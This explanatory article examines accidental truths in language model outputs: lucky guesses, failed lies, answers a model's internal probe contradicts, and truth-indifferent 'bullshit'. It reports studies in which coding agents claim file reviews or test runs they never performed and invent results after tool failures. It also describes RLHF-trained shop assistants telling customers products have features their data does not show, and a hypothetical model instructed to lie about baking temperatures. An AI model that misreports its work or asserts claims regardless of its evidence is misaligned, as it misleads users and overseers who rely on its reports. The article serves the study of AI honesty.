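# Accidental truths and failed lies in language model outputs

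## Truth, belief and the ways they come apart

An accidental truth is a true statement made by a speaker who does not believe it. People produce them when they bluff, guess, or tell a lie based on bad information. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce them too. A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing among likely continuations. This process does not guarantee that a correct sentence comes from a correct belief, or from any belief.

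A model asked what oven temperature most cake recipes call for can give the right answer, 350°F, in at least four ways. It may answer sincerely, giving 350°F however the user words the question and using 350°F in any recipe it writes. It may guess. A small model that met few recipes in training might rate 325, 350 and 375 about equally likely, and answer 350 this time and 375 the next. It may recite a stock phrase. "Bake at 350" is so common in cookery writing that a model could reproduce it even when a reading of its internal activity classes "cakes bake at 350°F" as false. Or it may try to lie and state a truth by accident. Suppose the model believes that cakes bake at 450°F and has instructions to spoil the user's cake. It recommends 350°F, expecting this to leave the middle raw, but the cake bakes properly because the model's belief was wrong.

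A real model can hold the mistaken belief in the last case. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model this belief by training it further on some 40,000 machine-written documents that treat 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes.

### Statement, belief and ground truth

The user reads the same answer in all four cases, so the answer alone is not enough to tell them apart. The statement, S, is what the model asserts in its output. The ground truth, T, is what is actually true. The belief, B, is either the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise or the answer its internal state encodes. These two measures can disagree, so it matters which one a researcher used.

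A statement is accurate when it matches the facts (S = T) and honest when it matches the speaker's belief (S = B). *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, also compares S with B, but it uses "accuracy" for the match between B and T. If an accurate statement contradicts the speaker's belief (S = T but S ≠ B), the belief must be wrong (B ≠ T). A lucky guess requires only that the speaker not know the answer. Someone with a correct belief on a point cannot produce an accidental truth about it, because any statement that contradicts the belief is also false.

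Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, work out when honesty and accuracy must coincide. In their definitions an answer y to a question about Y is truthful when Y = y. It is honest when y is the value that the speaker, given its observations x, rates most probable:

Pr(Y = y | x) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | x) for every alternative ŷ,

where the probabilities come from the speaker's own model of the world. Two football referees show how the definitions come apart. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes; he is honest and wrong because he lacks information. Another has linesmen who never err, but he thinks they have taken bribes, and so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, and wrong because his picture of the situation is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of environments,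 a speaker whose observations settle the answer and whose general competence passes some threshold will always guess correctly. Accidental truths would disappear there. Chatbots field plenty of questions that their information does not settle.

The definition handles guesses awkwardly. If the small model rates the three temperatures exactly equal, each of them satisfies the inequality, and every answer it could give is honest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to read a question as a request for the speaker's best guess, and they list other readings, including "is there a value you believe to be the case?" On that reading, the honest reply is no. A user who gets "350°F" with no hint of doubt will probably assume the model believed it, which is a reason to distinguish guesses from sincere answers.

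### Why two rows are not enough

Crossing truth with belief gives six cells.

| The speaker… | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| believes it | Sincere truth | Honest mistake |
| believes it is false | **Accidental truth:** failed lie or contradicted answer | Ordinary lie, or a familiar error recited |
| believes neither it nor its negation | **Accidental truth:** lucky guess | Unlucky guess |

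Accidental truths fill the two cells in bold. In the disbelieved row, purpose separates the cases: a failed lie is an attempt to deceive, while a contradicted answer is an accurate answer that a measure of the model's internal state marks as false, with no need for any plan behind it. (Philosophers dispute whether a failed lie is a lie at all.)

It is tempting to drop the bottom row and sort speakers into honest and dishonest. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, do this, and their model shows the cost. The model is a logic program that judges utterances under rival moral theories, and it begins by classifying them. It holds one set of facts for what the speaker believes and another for how the world is. An utterance is honest if its content holds in the speaker's set and dishonest if it does not; it is true or false according to the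 world's set. That yields four labels:

- objective truth: honest and true
- erroneous truth: honest and false
- objective lie: dishonest and false
- erroneous lie: dishonest and true

Their worked example adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo, a prisoner, believes that his comrade is hiding at a family house. He tells his interrogators to try the cemetery, and the comrade is in fact there. The program returns "erroneous lie".

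This works for Pablo, who has a definite view. But the program treats anything absent from the speaker's set of beliefs as false, never as unknown, and Icard and colleagues state that their model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its negation. In the cake example, the rules can therefore give three quite different events the same label, "erroneous lie". The attempt to spoil the cake receives it. So does the guess, because the guessing model has no entry for baking temperatures, which makes its answer dishonest, and 350°F is correct. The reciting model's answer also receives it if the model's internal state counts as its belief, because the rules compare content with belief and contain no term for an intention to deceive.

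Older work in logic separates bluffing from lying. van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, writes *Bp* for "the speaker believes p" and distinguishes three announcements of p: truthful (*Bp*), lying (*B¬p*) and bluffing (neither *Bp* nor *B¬p*). None of these conditions depends on whether p is true, so a truthful announcement can be false and a bluff can be correct. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reports that most philosophers require a liar to believe the statement false, but some require only that the liar not believe it true. This slightly weaker condition counts bluffs as lies too.

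Heidenreich's example of a speaker in the bottom row is an estate agent who says the previous tenants were happy, though he never knew them. If they were happy, his claim was true by luck. Logicians call this bullshit, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but the term fits only loosely. Frankfurt meant indifference to the truth, and a speaker can hold a firm belief and still not care whether what they say matches it.

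### What belief can mean for a language model

Placing an answer in the table requires finding out what the model believes. The easiest method is belief elicitation, which means asking the question neutrally, several times and in several wordings, and checking whether the answer stays the same.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a stricter test on the same idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they collected 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed link was

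logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The restriction on βⱼ means that a stronger belief can only make the matching decision more likely. If a model's answers had no common core, a z inferred from some of them would say little about the others. In highly capable models it ranked the held-out outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weak models did much worse.

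Their z also shows that the boundaries between the table's rows are imprecise. A z of 0.5 is a guess and 0.98 is a belief, but where 0.7 belongs is a matter of convention. Beliefs can also change as a model reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which stretch of reasoning the model happened to write first. A model can therefore form a belief while reasoning, so an answer that would have been a guess at the start may be sincere by the end. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a harder problem of the same kind. It treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict the system's behaviour, but notes that context easily changes a model's beliefs and that a model may read a description of a situation as a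 cue to role-play.

Another sign that someone believes cakes bake at 450°F is that they act on it when nobody has mentioned cakes and temperatures together. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by asking their altered models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also pressed the models to reconsider. In one transcript, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. This is close to the condition for a contradicted answer, in which the model has the familiar answer available but believes a different one.

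Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as whether a statement is true. Finding a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones does not by itself show belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) also requires the representation to be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests show why accuracy alone is not enough. Probes that scored above 80% on common facts fell to between 40 and 60% once the test set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which shows that they had not been detecting truth.

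When these kinds of evidence conflict, the label on a statement depends on which kind is used. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square). The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find what was wrong with a text that asserted the law, it correctly identified the law as false. That correction was honest if the model's answers under scrutiny show what it believed, but if its problem-solving does, the model made an accurate statement that contradicted its own belief. There may be no further fact that settles which measure is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

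### If models have no beliefs

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con". He argues that lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, and that a system whose architecture and data determine its output has no knowledge, motives or model of other minds. He concludes that such a system cannot make truthful claims either. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a related argument from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, that a bare language model knows nothing because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth, at least sometimes, because doing so helped them reproduce.

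Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer a version of the sceptical case that withstands this reply. They grant that a model may represent the world, but point out that imagining also represents things, and that a false belief is defective while a false imagining is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed when they fit the text, so a state that misrepresents the world but predicts well is not defective, and by this standard it is not a belief. Training on human ratings can change this if the raters reward truthfulness, since being true then becomes part of the states' function. On this account, a finished chatbot might have beliefs even though the raw model it was built from has none. Much would depend on whether the raters rewarded truth or only what looked true to them.

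*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which defends taking seriously the question of whether models have beliefs, notes that some philosophers understand belief in undemanding terms that do not require consciousness. Smolin and Wilder's results support attributing belief to models only in that modest, predictive sense, and they concede that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything.

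If the sceptic is right, every true statement by a model falls into the bottom row of the table, and "accidental" no longer distinguishes some true statements from others. The underlying differences remain, though, and most can be described in other terms. Lucky guesses lose the least in redescription, because an answer that changes between runs and happens to be right this time is a statistical fact about outputs, whatever one thinks of minds. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Frankfurt's idea in a similar way, counting as bullshit any process that is rewarded for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy, without requiring a bullshitter. A contradicted answer becomes a mismatch between two measurements, the output and the probe, and the mismatch may still help predict what the system will do next.

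The concept of a failed lie is the hardest to apply to a system without beliefs or intentions, because it requires both. Without them, only a mechanism remains, in which the system holds a wrong value, its instructions or training favour misleading output, and it produces a different value, which happens to be true. Engineers could test for this by correcting the stored value and checking whether the output becomes false. Rehak places responsibility for the deception with the companies and organisations that run the system, which do have interests and may know the truth.

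### True beliefs held for bad reasons

Luck can also affect how a belief is formed. Suppose a model sincerely believes that cakes bake at 350°F, but only because it misread a recipe for roast potatoes. Its answer is accurate and honest (S = B = T), so it is not an accidental truth in the sense used here. But the model lacks knowledge, which Hofweber and colleagues describe as true belief that is also especially well supported. The suspicious referee would be in the same position if he ignored his linesmen, trusted a hunch and got the call right, because he would be reporting what he thought.

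An accidental truth is a true statement that the model doesn't believe, whereas a badly founded belief is one that the model holds for a bad reason. Repeating the question in neutral wording may expose a guess, because the answer varies, or a failed lie, because the answer changes once the motive to deceive is gone. It won't expose the badly founded belief of the model with the potato recipe, which will answer 350°F every time, and a working probe will show that the model believes this answer. Finding the problem requires examining how the model reached the belief, or asking a question where the same bad reason leads to a wrong answer.

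## Lucky guesses and claims made without evidence

A language model writes an answer whether or not it has a settled one. The software picks each word partly at random, so the small model in the cake example will recommend 350°F about one time in three. It will use the same words as a model with a settled answer.

Turning off the randomness in a model's output doesn't prevent lucky guesses. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, with randomness at or near zero. They put each question in 32 wordings that differed only in details, such as "day" in place of "date". The 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time for people whose date stayed the same across all 32 wordings. For the other people, trivial changes in wording were enough to change its answer. Consistent answers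 could also be wrong. Falcon-7B, a weaker model, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people and was right about one of them.

The wording of an answer reveals little about how confident the model is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how sure an assertion sounds to a reader with how likely the model is to contradict it when sampled again. On its scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the tone is unrelated to the model's confidence. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

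One reason is that models learn hedging as a style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that small Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, which rarely hedges, almost never expressed doubt, even about impossible things such as time machines. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the tone of a prompt can also make a model sound more confident without making its confidence more informative.

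### How many correct answers are guesses

On a multiple-choice test it is possible to estimate the number of lucky guesses. Suppose each question has m options, and a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks evenly at random on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and 1/m of the second, so its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)/m.

With k = 0.4 and m = 4, accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55. Fifteen of those 55 percentage points come from guessing, so 27% of the correct answers are lucky.

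Solving for k gives the share that the model really knows:

k = (A − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

For a score of 55% this is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4 again. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the same correction to each question separately, because its questions have different numbers of options. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1/(m − 1), which makes the average score for even guessing zero. (Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers can also change whether guessing pays.)

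A quicker way to estimate the number of lucky answers is to divide the number of wrong answers by m − 1, because someone guessing evenly among m options makes an average of m − 1 errors for every lucky hit. If a model scores 90% on four-option questions, only about 3 percentage points of that score come from luck by this estimate. The estimate applies to the test as a whole and can't identify which answers were lucky.

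It also depends on the model either knowing an answer or guessing evenly among the options. In each row below, the model knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a four-option test, and only its behaviour on the other 60% changes.

| On the questions it does not know, the model… | Accuracy | k from the formula | Share of correct answers that are lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses evenly | 55% | 0.40 | 27% |
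| rules out two wrong options, then guesses | 70% | 0.60 | 43% |
| holds a false belief on half and guesses evenly on half | 47.5% | 0.30 | 16% |
| picks the last option 70% of the time, and the last option is always right | 82% | 0.76 | 51% |
| picks the last option 70% of the time and each other option 10%, and the first option is always right | 46% | 0.28 | 13% |

Partial knowledge makes the formula overstate what the model knows, and false beliefs make it understate it. A preference for one position can push the estimate either way. *SCOPE* (2025), a method for removing position bias from tests, defines a "lucky-rate" that takes the place of 1/m:

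ℓ = Σ pᵢqᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that the model picks position i without reading the options and qᵢ is the chance that the correct answer sits there. If the test's designers spread the correct answers evenly, ℓ equals 1/m however lopsided the model's preference is.

Even then, the preference can override a correct answer that the model only weakly favors. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system for scientific papers chose option D on 22 of 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly. Presenting the options in several orders and taking a majority vote changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

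A guess is much less likely to be right when the question is open. *The Polite Liar* describes a chatbot that stated the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and admitted, when challenged, that it had no access to a clock. If it picked a minute at random, it would be right once in 1,440 tries. Yes-or-no claims are much easier to get right by luck. If nine software builds in ten succeed, an agent that always reports success without checking will be right 90% of the time.

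### Two hidden worlds

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) identified unsupported claims without asking whether they were true. He gave models small tables of five candidates and asked them either to name the only candidate who qualified or to reply that the table did not establish one. In one puzzle, a candidate needed three YES entries to qualify. Lucas had three, while Emma had two and a third entry marked as not supplied. Bronder told the models that this meant unknown, not false, forbade them to guess, and allowed them to look up the missing entry.

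Every puzzle had two hidden completions. In one, Emma's missing entry was NO, so Lucas was the right answer. In the other, it was YES, so two people qualified and the right answer was that no single candidate was established. The model received the same text in both cases. If it named Lucas without looking up the entry, it was right in the first case and wrong in the second, and it couldn't determine from the text which case applied. A separate program, which didn't need the hidden value, flagged such claims by trying each possible value of the missing entry and checking whether the correct answer changed.

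Bronder collected 512 responses from the model Qwen3-32B, two for each of 256 puzzles. The model used the lookup in 469 responses and made an unsupported claim in 33, or about 6%. Its written reasoning on the Lucas puzzle included the point that a YES for Emma would create a second qualifier. The model then left her out because it could not confirm her entry, and named Lucas. Gemma 4 31B used the lookup all 512 times and made no unsupported claims.

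He then returned to each of the 33 conversations at the point of the claim and supplied a lookup result. The possible results differed by a single character. Qwen withdrew the claim in all 33 cases when the result ruled out the original answer, and kept it in all 33 when the result supported the answer. When the lookup returned no value, Qwen never changed its answer, so the extra turn alone had no effect.

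A separate experiment used 64 puzzles with a missing entry. Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. Scored against an answer key, 54 of its answers (84%) were correct, but only 43 (67%) were supported by what it had seen. About a fifth of its correct answers were therefore lucky. The near-even split between right and wrong results from how the hidden worlds were paired, so it doesn't indicate how often unsupported claims turn out true elsewhere. When Bronder had the program make the lookup after every flagged claim, Qwen corrected all 10 errors and kept the 11 lucky answers, now supported by evidence. A checker that looked only for wrong answers would have missed those 11.

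It is debatable whether Qwen was guessing. It made an unsupported claim on 31 puzzles in the main experiment, but on 29 of them it did so in only one of the two attempts, so by the test of repeated questioning it had no settled answer. Within a single response, however, it reasoned its way to Lucas and kept that answer after a lookup returned nothing, which looks more like a belief formed for a bad reason. Correct answers with faulty reasoning, known as flawed positives, cause separate problems in training.

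Bronder used artificial puzzles and tested each model in one set-up. The prompt formats differed between the models, and he ran Gemma with the sampling settings recommended for Qwen. Gemma may have had a perfect record because it responds to missing evidence, or because it uses any lookup available. Distinguishing these explanations would require puzzles with no missing evidence.

### Checks that agents never ran

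Coding agents, models that edit files and run commands on their own, usually finish a job by writing a report. If an agent writes "I ran the tests and they pass" without having run them, the first claim is false, but the second, that the tests pass, may still be true. If it is true and the agent had no other reason to believe it, the second claim is a lucky guess.

Agents sometimes report work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted defects in sets of files and asked 12 models to review the files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed a full review. In the runs with false claims, agents missed 720 of 1,237 chances to report a planted defect.

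Those 517 were mostly real findings, since agents across the study almost never reported a defect without having read the evidence for it. But an agent can be right by luck about the files it did not read, if it reports no further problems and those files happen to be clean. Smyth and colleagues did not count such cases.

*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, provides a closer match. In four reports, an agent claimed that code worked or had passed verification, although it had never run the final version of that code or of the relevant part. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. Last-minute edits are often harmless, so a claim like this could easily be true.

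Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 sampled reports from real coding sessions. They distinguish unsupported claims from false ones, so some of the unsupported claims may have been true. They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Probably few of these were true by luck, because users have little reason to challenge a report that turns out to be correct.

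An agent can have evidence for a claim it hasn't checked. One agent in the study reported that an installation command had created a file, but did not look for the file. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while an automatic detector built by Yang and colleagues flagged it. The annotators' view seems better, because what the command reliably does is evidence that the file exists, even if looking would have provided stronger evidence.

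Agents also invent results when a check fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) made models call tools that returned unusable data. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value that the data could not support, or declined to answer and gave an invented reason. Adding one sentence that required the model to mark the retrieval as OK or FAILED before answering cut the rate to 0.87%. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a research agent described a cross-check against two catalogues, of 30 and 14 items, that its code never produced.

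These studies show that agents make claims without evidence. None reports how many of the missing checks would have passed, so the share of those claims that are true by luck is unknown.

### Epistemic luck

Philosophers have long debated beliefs that are true by accident. On a traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to say he knew it.

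*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies two later ideas about this kind of luck to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. One is Duncan Pritchard's safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Smith's belief fails this condition because one coin more or less in his pocket would have made it false. Bronder's paired worlds come close to a laboratory version of this test, because the claim about Lucas is true in one world and false in another that differs by a single table entry.

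Repeated questioning is only a partial test for safety. Falcon-7B gave its one correct date under all 32 wordings of the question, so that answer looked safe. But it was just as consistent about 19 other people, and all of those dates were wrong. We can fairly conclude that whatever produced the dates was unreliable and got one right by luck.

Ernest Sosa distinguishes accurate performances from apt ones. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. If a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, the shot is accurate but not apt.

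Only some of these ideas apply to a pure guess. Gettier's cases require a justified belief, and a guesser has neither justification nor belief. Pritchard's condition also concerns beliefs, but it is easy to restate for answers by asking whether the same process could easily have given a false one. Sosa's contrast requires only an aim and some skill, so it applies unchanged. The small model's answer of 350°F is accurate but not apt. A model that rules out two of four options and then guesses correctly between the other two falls in between, since skill improved its odds but it still needed luck.

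Philosophers disagree about whether a guess counts as a belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, contrast Crispin Sartwell, who holds that a lucky guess is not knowledge because a guess is not a belief, with Robert Nozick, who holds that it is not knowledge because it has no justification. Their own definition for language models is consistent with Sartwell's view. Under it, a model believes a claim only if it assigns the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives, so a model that is equally confident in three oven temperatures doesn't believe any of them.

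### Indifference to the truth

A speaker can also know the answer and ignore it. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes this indifference from lying, because a liar has to keep track of what he believes is true in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter cares only about the effect of his words.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this into a measurement. For each of many statements they recorded p, the probability the model gave to the statement when asked about it as a multiple-choice question, and y, which is 1 if the model asserted the statement to a user and 0 if it denied it. Their Bullshit Index is

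BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) · √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average p for statements the model asserted, μ₀ is the average for those it denied, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it asserted. r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. Suppose the model asserts half of the statements, with μ₁ = 0.8, μ₀ = 0.4 and σ = 0.25. Then r = 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If the two averages move to 0.62 and 0.58 while σ and q stay the same, r falls to 0.08 and the index rises to 0.92, because the model's claims are now almost uncorrelated with its beliefs.

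A consistent liar scores low, just as an honest speaker does, because his claims still depend on his beliefs, but in reverse. The sign of r distinguishes the two. Even a perfectly honest speaker doesn't quite score zero, because p varies by degrees while y is binary. For example, if a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it asserts exactly those statements it rates above 0.5, its index is about 0.13.

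Liang and colleagues applied the index to a simulated shop, where a customer asks whether a product has a certain feature. The assistant's private data lists the feature as present or absent, or doesn't mention it. The researchers compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that evaluators rate highly. Here the ratings reflected the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the share of Llama-3-8b's answers that claimed the feature was present.

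| Assistant's data | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. When asked directly in multiple-choice form, the models still gave answers that largely matched the data, but what they told customers was less closely linked to those answers. The result covers only two small models and one kind of reward, and it relies on the models' own answers to measure belief. The index also becomes unstable when a model answers yes to nearly everything, because μ₀ is then calculated from very few denials.

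The trained assistant is right about almost every product that has the feature, but it would probably have said yes even if the feature were missing. Suppose half the products have the feature and the data always shows which. Before training, a yes meant an 88% chance that the feature was there. After training, it means a 59% chance, not much better than a coin toss. When the data doesn't show whether a product has the feature, a yes is a guess. Liang and colleagues count all such guesses as deceptive, but in a real shop some of those products would have the feature, and the customer would have no reason to complain.

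An indifferent speaker's true statements are accidental in the sense that their truth does not help explain why he made them. This can hold even when he believes what he says. If the data lists the feature, and the assistant registers this and says yes, then its statement, its belief and the fact all agree. A tester who compared the three would class the answer as a sincere truth, but the belief may have played no part in producing the answer. To find out, the tester would have to change the data to "absent" and see whether the assistant still says yes.

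## Correct answers that the model's internal state contradicts

The shop assistant's true claims at least agreed with its data, whereas a contradicted answer is correct even though the model's internal state marks it as false. Most research on such disagreements studies the reverse case, in which the model answers wrongly although a probe can read the correct answer from its activations. Most of the figures below for contradicted answers are therefore calculated from results published for other purposes.

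### How a probe works

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates it through a stack of layers. These vectors are its hidden states. To build a truth probe, researchers usually:

1. collect statements, or questions with answers, and label each one true or false
2. run them through the model and record the hidden state at the last word fragment, layer by layer
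3. fit a simple classifier to the vectors from each layer
4. pick the layer where the classifier works best on a second set of examples
5. test it on a third set that played no part in the earlier steps.

The classifier is typically

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w and b are the fitted numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true. Even simpler rules can work. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did about as well by averaging the vectors for correct answers and for incorrect ones, then checking which average a new vector was closer to.

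*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a trained probe as able to detect whether a model believes a statement. This assumes that the probe has learned to detect belief, but the labels in step 1 record only whether each statement is true. Training therefore rewards the probe for matching those labels, whether or not it uses the model's beliefs to do so.

Researchers often measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

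### Comparing the probe with the output

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The researchers trained each probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested all 30.

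Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, answered 93.2% of the questions correctly. The probe scored 95.0% overall and was right on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the model got wrong. Those figures determine all four combinations:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | 1,088 | **30 (contradicted answers)** |
| **Output wrong** | 52 | 30 |

The probe contradicted 30 of the model's 1,118 correct answers (2.7%), no more than we would expect from a slightly inaccurate instrument. If the probe's 60 errors had fallen at random, about 56 of them would have been on correct answers. These totals are therefore consistent with the model having disbelieved none of its answers.

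### How a bias can produce a correct answer

When a model can answer only YES or NO, its choice depends on one number, the margin:

m = u · h,

where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the model's output weights for YES and for NO. It answers YES if m is above zero. A probe reads the hidden state along its own direction, w, and often at an earlier layer, so it can pick up information that has little effect on m. A large constant push towards YES can also settle the answer whatever the rest of the computation indicates.

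Villuri and colleagues found such a bias toward YES in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested. It answered YES to all 1,200 questions, and its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Its margins still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.887), and a probe separated the two even better (AUC 0.964).

The researchers then moved the cut-off from zero to the median margin, which made half the answers NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, leaving about 228 errors. Because half the conclusions were valid and half the answers were YES, the errors must be split evenly between valid and invalid conclusions, so the corrected model rejected about 114 valid ones. The original model had accepted all of these, but it was right only because of its bias towards YES, since the part of the margin that varied with the content favoured NO.

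A stock phrase such as "bake at 350" could work the same way, by giving 350 a constant advantage that outweighs computations favouring 450.

Two errors can also cancel out and produce a correct answer. When Villuri and colleagues asked for the letters A and B instead of YES and NO, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, which is almost perfectly backwards. The model seems to have judged the conclusions well but attached its judgments to the wrong letters. It would therefore tend to choose the right letter when it had misjudged the conclusion.

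Larger models' answers may contradict their internal states less often. When the answers were YES and NO, the margin between their output scores had an AUC of 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.980 in the 8B model, compared with 0.989 for the probe in both. The output scores already contained most of what the probe detected.

### Correct answers in studies of hidden knowledge

Open questions allow many answers, so a probe has to rank them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and counting how often the correct one scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states does better on this measure than any score based on its output probabilities.

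Researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions each, on subjects such as authors and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. A probe that scored answers using the model's internal state beat the best output-based score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

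One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW" at 0.024, and ranked both correct answers above every wrong one.

The model rarely answers "Volvo", and may do so only because the word is in the question. The probe gave this answer a score of 0.080 but ranked it above everything except a fuller version of the same answer. A tester would call it a contradicted answer if they read the score as the probability that it is true, but not if they compared it with the alternatives. The ranking seems the better guide here, since the probe gave every candidate less than 0.5.

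The models produced at least one correct answer for 44.3% of questions on average, but the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest was correct for only 23.7%. For the remaining 20.6%, the probe ranked a wrong answer above every correct one the model had produced. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these correct answers could be guesses, and 1,000 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly.

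In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) put the facts in the prompt so that the test would not depend on what models had learned in training. They listed eight random pairings of a noun with an action, added 64 random word fragments as a distraction, and asked for the action that went with one noun. When the models answered wrongly, a probe found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight.

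They then used the probe to correct the models, in a version with six pairings. Whenever the probe and the output disagreed, they pushed the hidden state towards the probe's choice. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, but only 64% to 97% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct, depending on the model. Because they pushed only where the probe disagreed with the output, the probe must have contradicted at least the other 3% to 36%.

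Ravulapalli and colleagues attribute these losses to the probe misreading the model. Luck may also explain many of them. The worst case was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered only 32% of the questions correctly. If it guessed uniformly at random among the six actions whenever it did not know the answer, about 43% of its correct answers were lucky, and there would have been no correct belief behind them for a probe to detect.

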